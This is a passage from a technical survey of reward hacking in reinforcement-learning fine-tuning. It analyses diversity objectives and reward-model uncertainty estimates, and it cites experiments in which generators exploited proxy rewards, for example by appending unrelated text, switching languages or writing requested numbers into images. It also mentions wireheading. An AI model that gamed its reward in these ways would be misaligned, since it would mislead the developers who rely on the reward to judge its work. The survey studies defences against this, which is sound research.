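GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the 1 that the original model favoured, but not always. Training that only preserved the original ratio between the answers would never make a run settle on 2, but amplifying a chance lead could, which may explain the result.

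In the three-output example, the initial values of pᵢaᵢ do not determine which output wins, contrary to another claim by Sinha and colleagues. At the start, the push is 0.011 for A and 0.002 for E, so A gains on E. As A takes over, the average reward approaches 0.9 and A's advantage shrinks towards zero, while E's stays near 0.1. E eventually wins, and the mean true reward rises before it falls, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

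Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the output's current probability. This cancels the factor that amplifies popular outputs, and the distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its reward becomes a stationary point of training. A KL penalty then pulls the generator part of the way back towards the reference model. The method estimates an output's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. Because long texts and images almost never repeat exactly, the method would divide every reward in the group by the same number, and GRPO's normalisation would cancel the change. The method therefore needs a rule for deciding when two outputs count as the same.

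### Giving all good outputs the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold τ for a good output. Among the sampled outputs that reach it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Training then uses the adjusted reward

- r(y), if r(y) is below τ
- r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)), if r(y) is at least τ

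Substituting the adjusted reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π₀(y) for every output above the threshold. These outputs all get the same probability, proportional to π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β), while outputs below the threshold keep their usual weights. The method does not require measuring how much outputs differ.

But the threshold applies to the proxy reward, so with τ = 0.8 all three outputs in the example qualify, and each gets a third of the probability. If A is the anchor and β = 0.02, the adjusted reward is 0.90 for A and B but 0.96 for E, because MARA raises the exploit's reward for being rare.

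### The main diversity objectives

An entropy bonus adds η · H(π) to the objective, where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is largest when all outputs are equally likely. The KL penalty already contains such a bonus, since

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

Its other term favours outputs that the reference model finds likely. With an extra bonus of weight η, the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive is proportional to

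π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

The bonus weakens the influence of the reward, but it also flattens the reference distribution, which favours rare outputs. In the example, E has 66% of the probability when β and η are both 0.02. Raising β to 0.04 with no bonus weakens the reward equally but leaves E with 28%.

Entropy also treats two wordings of the same joke as different outputs. Other objectives therefore use a distance d between outputs, usually computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents meaning or appearance. The simplest version adds the average distance to the reward of each of n outputs in a group:

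rᵢ + α · (1/(n − 1)) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

A known weakness of average distance is that it can be high even when outputs form a few tight clusters. For four outputs on a line from 0 to 1, placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing them evenly gives only 0.56, even though the evenly spaced outputs are more varied. To avoid this weakness, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead adds α · log det L, where L is the matrix of dot products between the outputs' embeddings. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span, so it falls to zero if two outputs coincide, however far they are from the rest. Because its logarithm can then fall without limit, the practical version adds the identity matrix to L.

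Adding two rewards requires a weight that suits both scales. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, avoid this by multiplying the quality reward by the output's average distance from the others, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For images, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, multiply the advantage by a novelty score, the distance to the nearest other picture in the group:

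shaped advantageᵢ = aᵢ · min d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over j ≠ i, if aᵢ > 0; otherwise aᵢ

A low-scoring picture therefore gains nothing from being unusual.

Generative flow networks make an output's probability proportional to its reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for designing molecules, which a generator can build one piece at a time. The network learns an amount of flow for each possible step. The flow into any unfinished object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. The generator chooses each step with a probability proportional to that step's flow.

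For E, A and B, the total flow is 1 + 0.9 + 0.85 = 2.75. If the generator first decides between E and the rest, a flow of 1.75 goes to the rest, then splits into 0.9 for A and 0.85 for B. A's probability is therefore (1.75/2.75) · (0.9/1.75) = 0.9/2.75, or 33%. The flow equations also add up the different routes to the same object, so that a molecule that can be assembled in many orders doesn't appear too often.

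These probabilities hold only once the network satisfies its equations. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) identify the main limit on learning as the difficulty of finding varied high-probability regions during training. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) applies the approach to image generation.

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which is also a problem for proportional sampling. Adding 5 to every score does not change the KL-penalised optimum, but under proportional sampling it gives each of the three outputs a probability between 33% and 34%. Subtracting 0.8 instead gives E a probability of 57%. Bengio and colleagues suggest controlling selectivity by raising the reward to a power, but a power of 10 would give E 65%. A flow network could also use π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) as its reward,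 but it would then reproduce the KL-penalised optimum, including the exploit. The diversity of the outputs depends more on the chosen target than on the flow equations.

### The two defences on E, A and B

The table applies several of these rules to the three outputs. The KL weight is β = 0.02 except in the row for proportional sampling, which uses no KL penalty.

| | E | A | B | Mean true reward |
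|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.8% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 0.14 |
| Uncertainty penalty of 0.15 on E | 0.3% | 92.1% | 7.6% | 0.89 |
| Entropy bonus, η = 0.02 | 65.7% | 26.7% | 7.6% | 0.31 |
| Sampling in proportion to the proxy | 36.4% | 32.7% | 30.9% | 0.56 |
| MARA with τ = 0.8 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.58 |
| Penalty of 0.2 on E, then MARA with τ = 0.82 | 0.01% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.87 |

The uncertainty penalty removes the error but does not restore variety, while proportional sampling does the opposite. Proportional sampling's mean true reward is 0.56, which is four times that of the undefended generator but below the untrained reference model's 0.86. The reference model produced the exploit only 2% of the time, and proportional sampling does not take that low probability into account.

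Combining the defences can achieve both aims, but only if their settings are compatible. A penalty of 0.15 gives E the same score as B, so no threshold could keep B and exclude E. Under proportional sampling, the same penalty only reduces E's share from 36% to 33%. The penalty works well in the second row because a low β magnifies small differences, which is also why B nearly disappears.

### Whether variety prevents exploitation

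Several papers present diversity as protection against reward hacking. *PAST* (2026) adds a reward for exploration when training an image generator and reports that this greatly reduces the risk, citing sample images as evidence. But *PAST* counts a lack of diversity in outputs as reward hacking, so part of this claim is true by definition. It is less certain whether the true reward also improves.

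One argument for diversity is that it prevents a single exploit from making up all of the outputs. Suppose the generator produces pairs of outputs, E, A and B have nothing in common, and the determinant objective uses α = β. The ideal distribution over pairs then never repeats an output within a pair. At β = 0.02, E appears in 99% of the pairs, so it makes up about half of all outputs instead of 85%. A real generator would gain less, because independent draws cannot avoid repeats. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a similar argument about wireheading, in which a learner tampers with its own reward. It argues that a learner can try wireheading without collapsing onto it if the update rule provides only a finite amount of reinforcement.

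Diversity can also help a generator find good outputs that it would otherwise miss. He and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a toy problem with several high-reward clusters, one with a tenth of the others' reference density. Ordinary training collapsed with a small β and failed to raise the reward with a large one. Training with the novelty score reached all the clusters, including the rare one. The rewards in this problem were correct, so the experiment demonstrates better coverage but not resistance to exploitation.

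The case for diversity is strongest when someone checks the outputs afterwards. In drug discovery, the proxy may be a quick simulation, followed by laboratory tests. Bengio and colleagues argue that variety matters most when the proxy is itself uncertain, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes variety as protection against a misspecified proxy. In the example, a batch of ten outputs from the undefended generator consists entirely of exploits 19% of the time. Under proportional sampling, this happens about once in 25,000 batches. A laboratory that needs only one good candidate is almost safe, but a chatbot user who sees a single answer still gets an exploit 36% of the time.

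Exploits can also be varied. When twenty different exploits replace E, as in the earlier variant of the example, their combined share under the KL-penalised optimum is still 85%, but it rises from 36% to 92% under proportional sampling and from 33% to 91% under MARA. Both methods allocate probability by counting outputs, so they favour whichever group has more members. A batch of ten from the proportional sampler then consists entirely of exploits 43% of the time.

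A good distance measure would treat twenty versions of one exploit as a single output if they shared their content. Li and colleagues, for example, train a classifier to group answers with the same meaning. But the image generator that Black and colleagues trained wrote the requested number into its pictures, and it could do so with any animal against any background. An embedding that represents animals and backgrounds would score those pictures as varied, although they all exploit the same mistake in the reward.

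Noise can also look novel. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a language model for correct final answers plus diversity, it learned to solve the problem and then append unrelated material. After they multiplied the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt, the model instead appended text that superficially resembled the question. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a language model to give different answers under numbered roles, reports similar exploits, such as switching languages.

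The usual reply is to reward diversity only in outputs that are already good. *Forty Shades of Blue* scores five responses from the frozen original model to set a minimum for each prompt, and a new response below that minimum gets no diversity reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) requires a correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that their model stopped appending text when a reward model graded the whole response. These conditions exclude noise that gets a low quality score, but they cannot exclude E, which has the highest quality score of the three. A correctness check is a stronger condition than a learned reward model, but as the appended text showed, it does not constrain any part of the response it doesn't examine.

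A novelty measure is another proxy, and on hard problems it may be easier to satisfy than the main reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* acknowledges this risk and caps the diversity reward. The practical version of the determinant objective has a built-in cap. In a group of k outputs, each output contributes between 0 and log(1 + k), or at most 1.6 for a group of four, before multiplying by α. A cap limits how much reward a generator can gain by exploiting the novelty measure, but it also limits how much the measure can counteract an exploit that the reward model strongly overrates.

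Some diversity rewards mainly discourage faults that developers already know about. *RebuttalAgent* (2026), which trains a language model to answer peer reviewers, gives a bonus for responses that differ in meaning from a set of generic examples. Without the bonus, the model produced repetitive templates that scored well. The bonus works against this exploit because the developers had already identified it and supplied examples. An unfamiliar exploit would differ from those examples and so earn the bonus.

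Novelty scores favour an exploit most when it is rare. The earlier GRPO group had one E, four As and three Bs. If copies of an output are identical and different outputs are a distance of 1 apart, the rule of He and colleagues multiplies each A's small positive advantage by zero, because A has duplicates, and leaves E's advantage of about +2.3 unchanged. The exploit, E, is then the only output that the update encourages. Once the group contains six Es, one A and one B, the rule multiplies E's advantage by zero, but A and B still have negative advantages and so become less likely. The rule of Li and colleagues also favours E when it is rare, but in the second group it would rank E last, with effective rewards of 0.29 for E, 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B.

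Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, try to keep image generators' outputs varied without using a novelty score. They train only some of the denoising steps at first and add more later. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that updating fewer steps preserves more of the original distribution's spread. They also suggest that training every step gives the optimiser more freedom to find degenerate pictures with high rewards. Training fewer steps offers protection similar to that of a KL penalty, because it limits how far the generator can move, and it does not depend on recognising which unusual pictures are good.

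A diversity objective favours high-scoring outputs that have low reference probability. Raters have probably seen few outputs like these, so their scores are also suspect, which is a reason to apply an uncertainty penalty. Neither the generator nor the novelty measure can distinguish an undiscovered good answer from an undiscovered exploit. Doing so requires new ratings or a reward model whose uncertainty is higher for the exploit.

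## Direct tests of whether reward models know when they are wrong

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, directly compares four uncertainty estimators, which differ mainly in how much of the network they allow to vary. Most papers that use an uncertainty penalty choose one estimator and report whether the generator improved, which is weak evidence of whether the estimate is higher for exploits than for good outputs.

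### Ensembles of models, adapters and heads

The most thorough ensemble consists of separately trained reward models. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made several copies of one pretrained language model and gave each a new output layer with random starting weights. They trained every layer of each copy on human comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each copy learned from a different half of the data.

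The members of a low-rank adapter ensemble share one pretrained network, and each adds its own small trainable corrections to the network's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so for a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix and a rank of 16, each member trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The members can still learn to represent text differently because the corrections act inside the network.

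The lightest version freezes the network and trains several small heads on its embedding of the prompt and output. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) first trains one full reward model and then ten linear heads on the same two-billion-parameter network. The heads in *RewardUQ* are small neural networks with two layers of 128 units. In both designs, all heads receive the same embedding. If the embedding of an exploit is almost identical to that of a good answer, no head can separate the two, and nothing makes the heads' scores differ more on the exploit than on the good answer.

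For every type of ensemble, the reward r is the mean of the members' scores and the uncertainty u is their standard deviation.

### Two extra loss terms

Each head in *RewardUQ* minimises

comparison loss + (w₁/d) · ‖θ − θ₀‖² + w₂ · average of (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

where θ stands for the head's d parameters, θ₀ for their random starting values, and w₁ and w₂ for weights that the developer sets.

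The second term keeps each head near its own starting point. The comparisons pull all the heads towards similar scores on familiar outputs. Where the comparisons have no influence, the heads keep their different starting values and so continue to disagree, which is how an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should behave. *RewardUQ* turns off ordinary weight decay, which would reduce this disagreement by pulling every head towards zero.

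The third term centres the rewards, because each head's zero point is otherwise arbitrary. Suppose one head scores a pair of answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. Both predict a 73% preference for the first answer, yet the standard deviation between the heads is 3.5 on each answer. Centring changes both heads' scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the apparent disagreement. Without centring, a rule that takes the minimum score would use only the first head's scores. Gleave and Irving avoid the problem by measuring disagreement about the probability that one summary beats another, which these offsets don't affect.

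Centring can also hide a gap in the data. In the earlier example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, raters never compare search-tool answers with direct ones. The centring term pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, so every head scores both groups around zero. The heads' scores then agree, although the data contain no evidence that the groups are about equally good.

*RewardUQ* describes centring as crucial, but its search for the best settings gave the centring term zero weight for three of the ten networks on which it trained heads. Large offsets evidently do not arise in every training run, but assuming they are absent is still risky because the comparison loss does not prevent them.

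### Estimates from a single trained network

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and treats the variation between repeated passes as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies it to a language model trained by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that fits the generator to comparisons without a separate reward model. The implied reward of an output is a constant times log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Twenty random dropout patterns give twenty rewards. The loss has no centring term, but the ratio itself limits offsets because the probabilities under each pattern must sum to one, so no pattern can raise the probability of every output. The spread of the rewards depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer has to choose. *RewardUQ* tried 1%, 5% and 10%.

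A Bayesian linear head gives a formula for the uncertainty. The reward is a weighted sum of the embedding z, and the developer starts from a normal prior distribution over the weights. Training finds the most probable weights, and a Laplace approximation then fits a normal distribution around them. With z⁺ and z⁻ for the embeddings of the chosen and rejected outputs, the calculation is

H = Σ p(1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + ν · I, and u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

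where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, ν sets the strength of the prior and I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions along which raters have compared many outputs, and its inverse makes u small there.

*RewardUQ* omits the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, ν = 1, and there are 100 comparisons in which the outputs differ by 1 in the first number and not at all in the second. Without the factor, H has 101 and 1 on its diagonal, so an output with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.10 and one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, omitting it treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is, which at least halves the uncertainty in directions the comparisons cover well.

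The simplified formula measures how well the comparisons cover an output's features, without using the raters' choices. This helps find unfamiliar outputs, but the formula cannot flag a familiar feature that the reward model has learned to overvalue.

Other reward models output a distribution directly. A mean-variance model predicts a normal distribution for each output's reward, and the variance moves the predicted preference closer to 50%. If one output's mean reward is 2 higher than another's, the predicted probability that it is preferred is normally 88%, but it falls to about 73% if each reward has a variance of 4. *RewardUQ* classes this variance as randomness in the data rather than epistemic uncertainty.

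Quantile models predict several points of the reward distribution. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one with the pinball loss. At the 90% level, this loss is 0.9 per unit when a prediction is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high, so the best prediction is the value below which 90% of rewards fall. Pan and colleagues use half the width of an interval between quantiles as the uncertainty estimate and adjust the intervals on held-out data. A wide interval can reflect varied ratings as well as missing data.

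### How to measure the quality of an estimate

*RewardUQ* turns each reward estimate r into an interval, r ± m·u, where u is the estimate's uncertainty and m is a chosen multiplier. The probability that one output is preferred over another then also has a range. Suppose two outputs have rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, u is 0.2 for both, and m is 2. Their intervals run from 0.6 to 1.4 and from 0 to 0.8, and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 65%, with a range of 45% to 80%.

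These bounds assume that one reward could be at the top of its interval while the other is at the bottom, which is too cautious when the two errors are positively correlated. For example, uncertainty about how much raters value politeness may make both rewards uncertain without making it uncertain which of two equally polite answers is better. For a Bayesian head, replacing z in the formula for u with the difference between the two embeddings would account for this correlation.

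Expected calibration error (ECE) checks predicted probabilities by grouping predictions of similar size, taking the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps. If a reward model predicts 80% for a group of comparisons and raters agree with it 70% of the time, that group's gap is 0.10.

*RewardUQ* adds the expected bound calibration error (EBCE), which counts error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. A lower bound of 60% produces an error if the observed frequency is 55%, but not if it is 75%. Each comparison appears in both orders, so the errors for the upper and lower bounds are equal.

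A model can score perfectly on ECE or EBCE without being informative. If every comparison appears in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero, and a model that always gives an interval from 0% to 100% has an EBCE of zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore bases its comparisons on proper scoring rules, which also reward informative predictions. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a perfect predictor gets zero.

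Hahami and colleagues suggest using the Brier score in training too, because the usual labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically. This remedy requires labels that record the degree of preference. Like the Brier score, the usual comparison loss is a proper scoring rule, so changing the loss alone would not recover information missing from the labels.

### The *RewardUQ* comparison

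*RewardUQ* compared 20 small heads, eight low-rank adapters, dropout with 20 patterns and the Bayesian linear head. It started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 networks already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* tested the adapters and dropout only on networks with up to 4 billion parameters.

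The researchers chose settings using UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 62,000 training pairs. They kept only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 and an EBCE of at most 0.01 on held-out pairs, then ranked those by a score described below. They also trained on the Skywork preference dataset (about 77,000 pairs) and the Tulu 3 dataset (about 273,000). The final test used RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

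The ranking score calls a prediction confident if the two outputs' intervals do not overlap. With T correct predictions and F incorrect ones, it equals

(confident and correct)/(T + 0.2F) − (confident and incorrect)/(F + 0.2T)

The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting network mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Bayesian head and the small heads, which both use a frozen embedding, did much better when the starting network was already a reward model. When it was a general language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which change the embedding during training.

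The ranking score mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimate, as three invented reward models tested on 1,000 comparisons show:

| Hypothetical reward model | Confident and correct | Confident and incorrect | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, sometimes unsure | 400 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 0.37 |
| 80% accurate, always confident | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 0.40 |
| 90% accurate, always confident | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0.62 |

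The first model is wrong in 9% of its confident predictions and the second in 20%, yet the second scores higher. A developer who wanted to avoid confident errors would choose the first. The third row shows that greater accuracy alone can raise the score of a model with no uncertainty estimate by 0.22. Such a model can also satisfy both calibration limits with intervals of zero width, if its predicted probabilities are accurate on average.

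*RewardUQ* reports that networks that started from a reward model chose the preferred output more often and made more confident correct predictions. Their advantage is therefore partly in accuracy. That is a good reason to use them, but it does not establish how much better their uncertainty estimates are at a given accuracy.

The ranking score also rose more slowly as networks grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. The detailed results give this explanation only limited support. Confident errors became rarer with size, though more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. EBCE, a clearer sign of overconfidence, rose sharply for the small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter network. But small networks were also slightly overconfident when they made firm predictions, even though most of their predictions were close to 50%.

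Comparisons between estimators also depend on the interval multiplier, m. *RewardUQ* used m = 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Changing m alters which intervals overlap but not how an estimator ranks outputs by uncertainty. That ranking would matter more than interval width to a developer who planned to tune the strength of an uncertainty penalty.

### Good calibration with poor error detection

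Gleave and Irving tested the order more directly. They trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained an ensemble on part of the data, and measured how far each of the ensemble's predictions was from the truth.

The highest rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the comparisons in the same order. Larger networks and ensembles with more members did modestly better. Training the members on different halves of the data seemed to help, but the difference was within the margin of error.

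In a separate test with human labels, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so they were much more reliable than its estimates of where they were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

They also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons and obtained a label for the one with the most disagreement, up to a total of 4,096. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. This fits the weak correlation, though it could also mean that the comparisons in the pool were about equally informative.

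The experiment used networks of at most 1.3 billion parameters, so its exact correlation may not apply to current reward models. *RewardUQ* does not report an equivalent correlation. It shows that current estimators can satisfy standard calibration measures, but Gleave and Irving's ensemble also came close to satisfying them and still detected its errors poorly.

### When the generator changes the test

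*RewardUQ* leaves out generator training so that reinforcement learning does not obscure the quality of the estimates. Its test outputs therefore do not come from optimisation against a reward model. In the three-output example, suppose the predicted preferences are off by 0.5 for comparisons involving the exploit E and exactly right for all others. If 2% of the comparisons involve E, the ECE is 0.01, well within the limit. If 85% do, which is E's share of the outputs of the optimum at β = 0.02, the same reward model has an ECE of 0.42.

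Pan and colleagues' intervals have the same problem. Their coverage guarantee requires new outputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data (the order in which the outputs arrived must carry no information), and training the generator breaks that condition.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration as the generator changed. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a larger model as a judge. The judge returned the probability that the final answer was correct, adjusted using two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training.

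Across 25,600 answers sampled during training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074. The ECE was 0.141 for a judge that had the same underlying network and the same type of adjustment but took its probabilities from next-word predictions. The first judge also had a lower Brier score (0.077 compared with 0.106), so vaguer predictions alone don't explain the improvement. Whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on raters' preferences, so low confidence here mostly reflects the judge's limits.

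Calibration was worse on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the original generator mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, while 17% were. This overestimate matters less to group-relative training if it is equal for every answer to a problem, because it then cancels, but one cannot tell from the averages whether it was equal.

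Training lasted only 100 steps, and accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with no sign of reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can persist through useful training, but it does not test whether the judge would detect an exploit. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge.

Yu and colleagues tested their estimate more severely, by selecting the best of up to 512 answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error on a new answer as the uncertainty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with selection by reward alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

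Selecting the answer with the lowest uncertainty and ignoring the reward gave 80.3%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers. On two other benchmarks, for which the small network had seen no training examples, using uncertainty alone did better than combining it with the reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the final accuracies were 22.1% for uncertainty alone, 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for reward alone. The uncertainty estimate was a good guide to which answers to avoid, but these results do not show that it could tell good unusual answers from bad ones.

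The choice of features also mattered. When Yu and colleagues predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's, the best final accuracy on GSM8K across the penalty strengths tested was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model would have to change before an output's advantage changed sign. For a linear head, the smallest such change is

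|advantage| / distance between the output's embedding and the group's average embedding

where the advantage omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Training gives less weight to outputs for which this number is small. In experiments with a gold reward model, Ono and colleagues report that the reward model also remained more accurate on the generator's outputs during training. This is evidence about the method as a whole, since the reweighting changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

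The distance in the formula is the one a Bayesian head would use if H were a multiple of the identity matrix. The developer can therefore compute it without the reward model's training data, but the formula treats all directions alike, however well that data covers them. The formula can also favour an exploit that the reward model strongly overrates. In the earlier group of one E, four As and three Bs, E's reward exceeds the group mean by 0.106 and A's by 0.006. E's advantage is 17 times as large, so E would be scored as less reliable than A only if its embedding were more than 17 times as far from the average.

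### Errors that the members share

Better estimates of disagreement would still miss errors that all ensemble members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Their proof treats each member's score as true quality plus that member's error. If an output's true quality were higher by any amount h and every member's error were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same, so no calculation based only on the scores can detect the difference. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a human rating or a checked answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

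They also quantify partly shared errors. If J members have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is the same as for

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. In a test on answers from two small language models, four reward models from three families were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, disagreement falls to less than half of what four independent members would show, measured as a variance, while the variance of their average error is more than two and a half times as large. An ensemble can therefore look more certain because its members make the same mistakes.

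The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab estimated errors by subtracting another reward model's score, and any mistake in that score looks like an error shared by all four members. A second test used five reward models and known GSM8K answers. Choosing the best of 32 answers by the average score modestly improved the true quality of the selected answer, compared with using a single model's score. No other rule, including one that penalised disagreement, clearly did better than the average. Only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct, so the test had little power to detect small differences.

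In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked how much three reward models disagreed while training generators against them. They report more disagreement and more reward hacking in generators whose earlier training had kept them closer to a reference model. The evidence is weak. They tested only three generators, and the reported gap between proxy and true reward was mostly negative. Under their definition, a negative gap means that the proxy improved less than the true reward, but they interpret it as the opposite. The gap also reached about minus three million, probably because the calculation divides by an initial accuracy that can be close to zero.

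*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which a generator was trained against the combined judgement of several language models. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The generator had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong, so a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect on those answers.

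## Experiments in which the true reward is known

A reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary answers may still become unreliable once a generator trains against it. The most direct test of a defence is to train a generator with it and track the true reward throughout. Gao and colleagues made this affordable by using a large gold reward model in place of human raters. Designers of drugs and proteins can sometimes do better by measuring the property they want in a laboratory.

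### The first experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on reward-model ensembles in 2023. Their generator was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter model from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback. The gold model labelled the better of two answers to each of 46,000 instructions. In a second version of the data, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

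They then trained five proxy reward models at each of three sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters). The five were trained on the same labels and differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. They combined the five scores using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. They optimised each combined score with best-of-n sampling, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt (about 8.4 nats), and, in separate runs, with 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

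In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the proxies' rewards alone still led to overoptimisation, as the gold score peaked and then fell. The score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum reward or a variance penalty.

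These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, a problem that win rates avoid. With noisy labels, the answer selected by the variance penalty had a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice 58.2% of the time. The figure was 58.3% for the minimum and 57.8% for the mean, so the mean did almost as well by this measure despite its fall. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of each difference, so a few very bad answers would hardly change it.

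The results for the smallest and largest proxies, again with noisy labels, separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty:

| Proxy size | Best-of-n: mean | Best-of-n: variance penalty | Reinforcement learning: mean | Reinforcement learning: variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Each figure is a win rate against a single proxy of the same size. In best-of-n sampling, most of the advantage came from averaging. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added seven or eight points, although the win rates varied by more than three points depending on which single proxy was used for comparison.

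In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty each reduced the fall in the gold score, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which worked without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy and noisy labels, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and the final gold score was much lower. The combination probably works because the ensemble lowers the reward for outputs on which its members disagree, while a weak KL penalty keeps the generator away from distant outputs that all five members overrate. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the gold score remained stable under the combined defences.

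Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the proxies disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained on the mean, so training was moving it towards outputs on which the proxies disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. A generator penalised for disagreement will reduce it whether or not its answers improve, so the gold score is better evidence that the penalty worked.

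A proxy's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict how well it would resist optimisation, so choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set would not have reliably selected a resistant one. In the best-of-n runs with clean labels, the proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

### Several heads on one network

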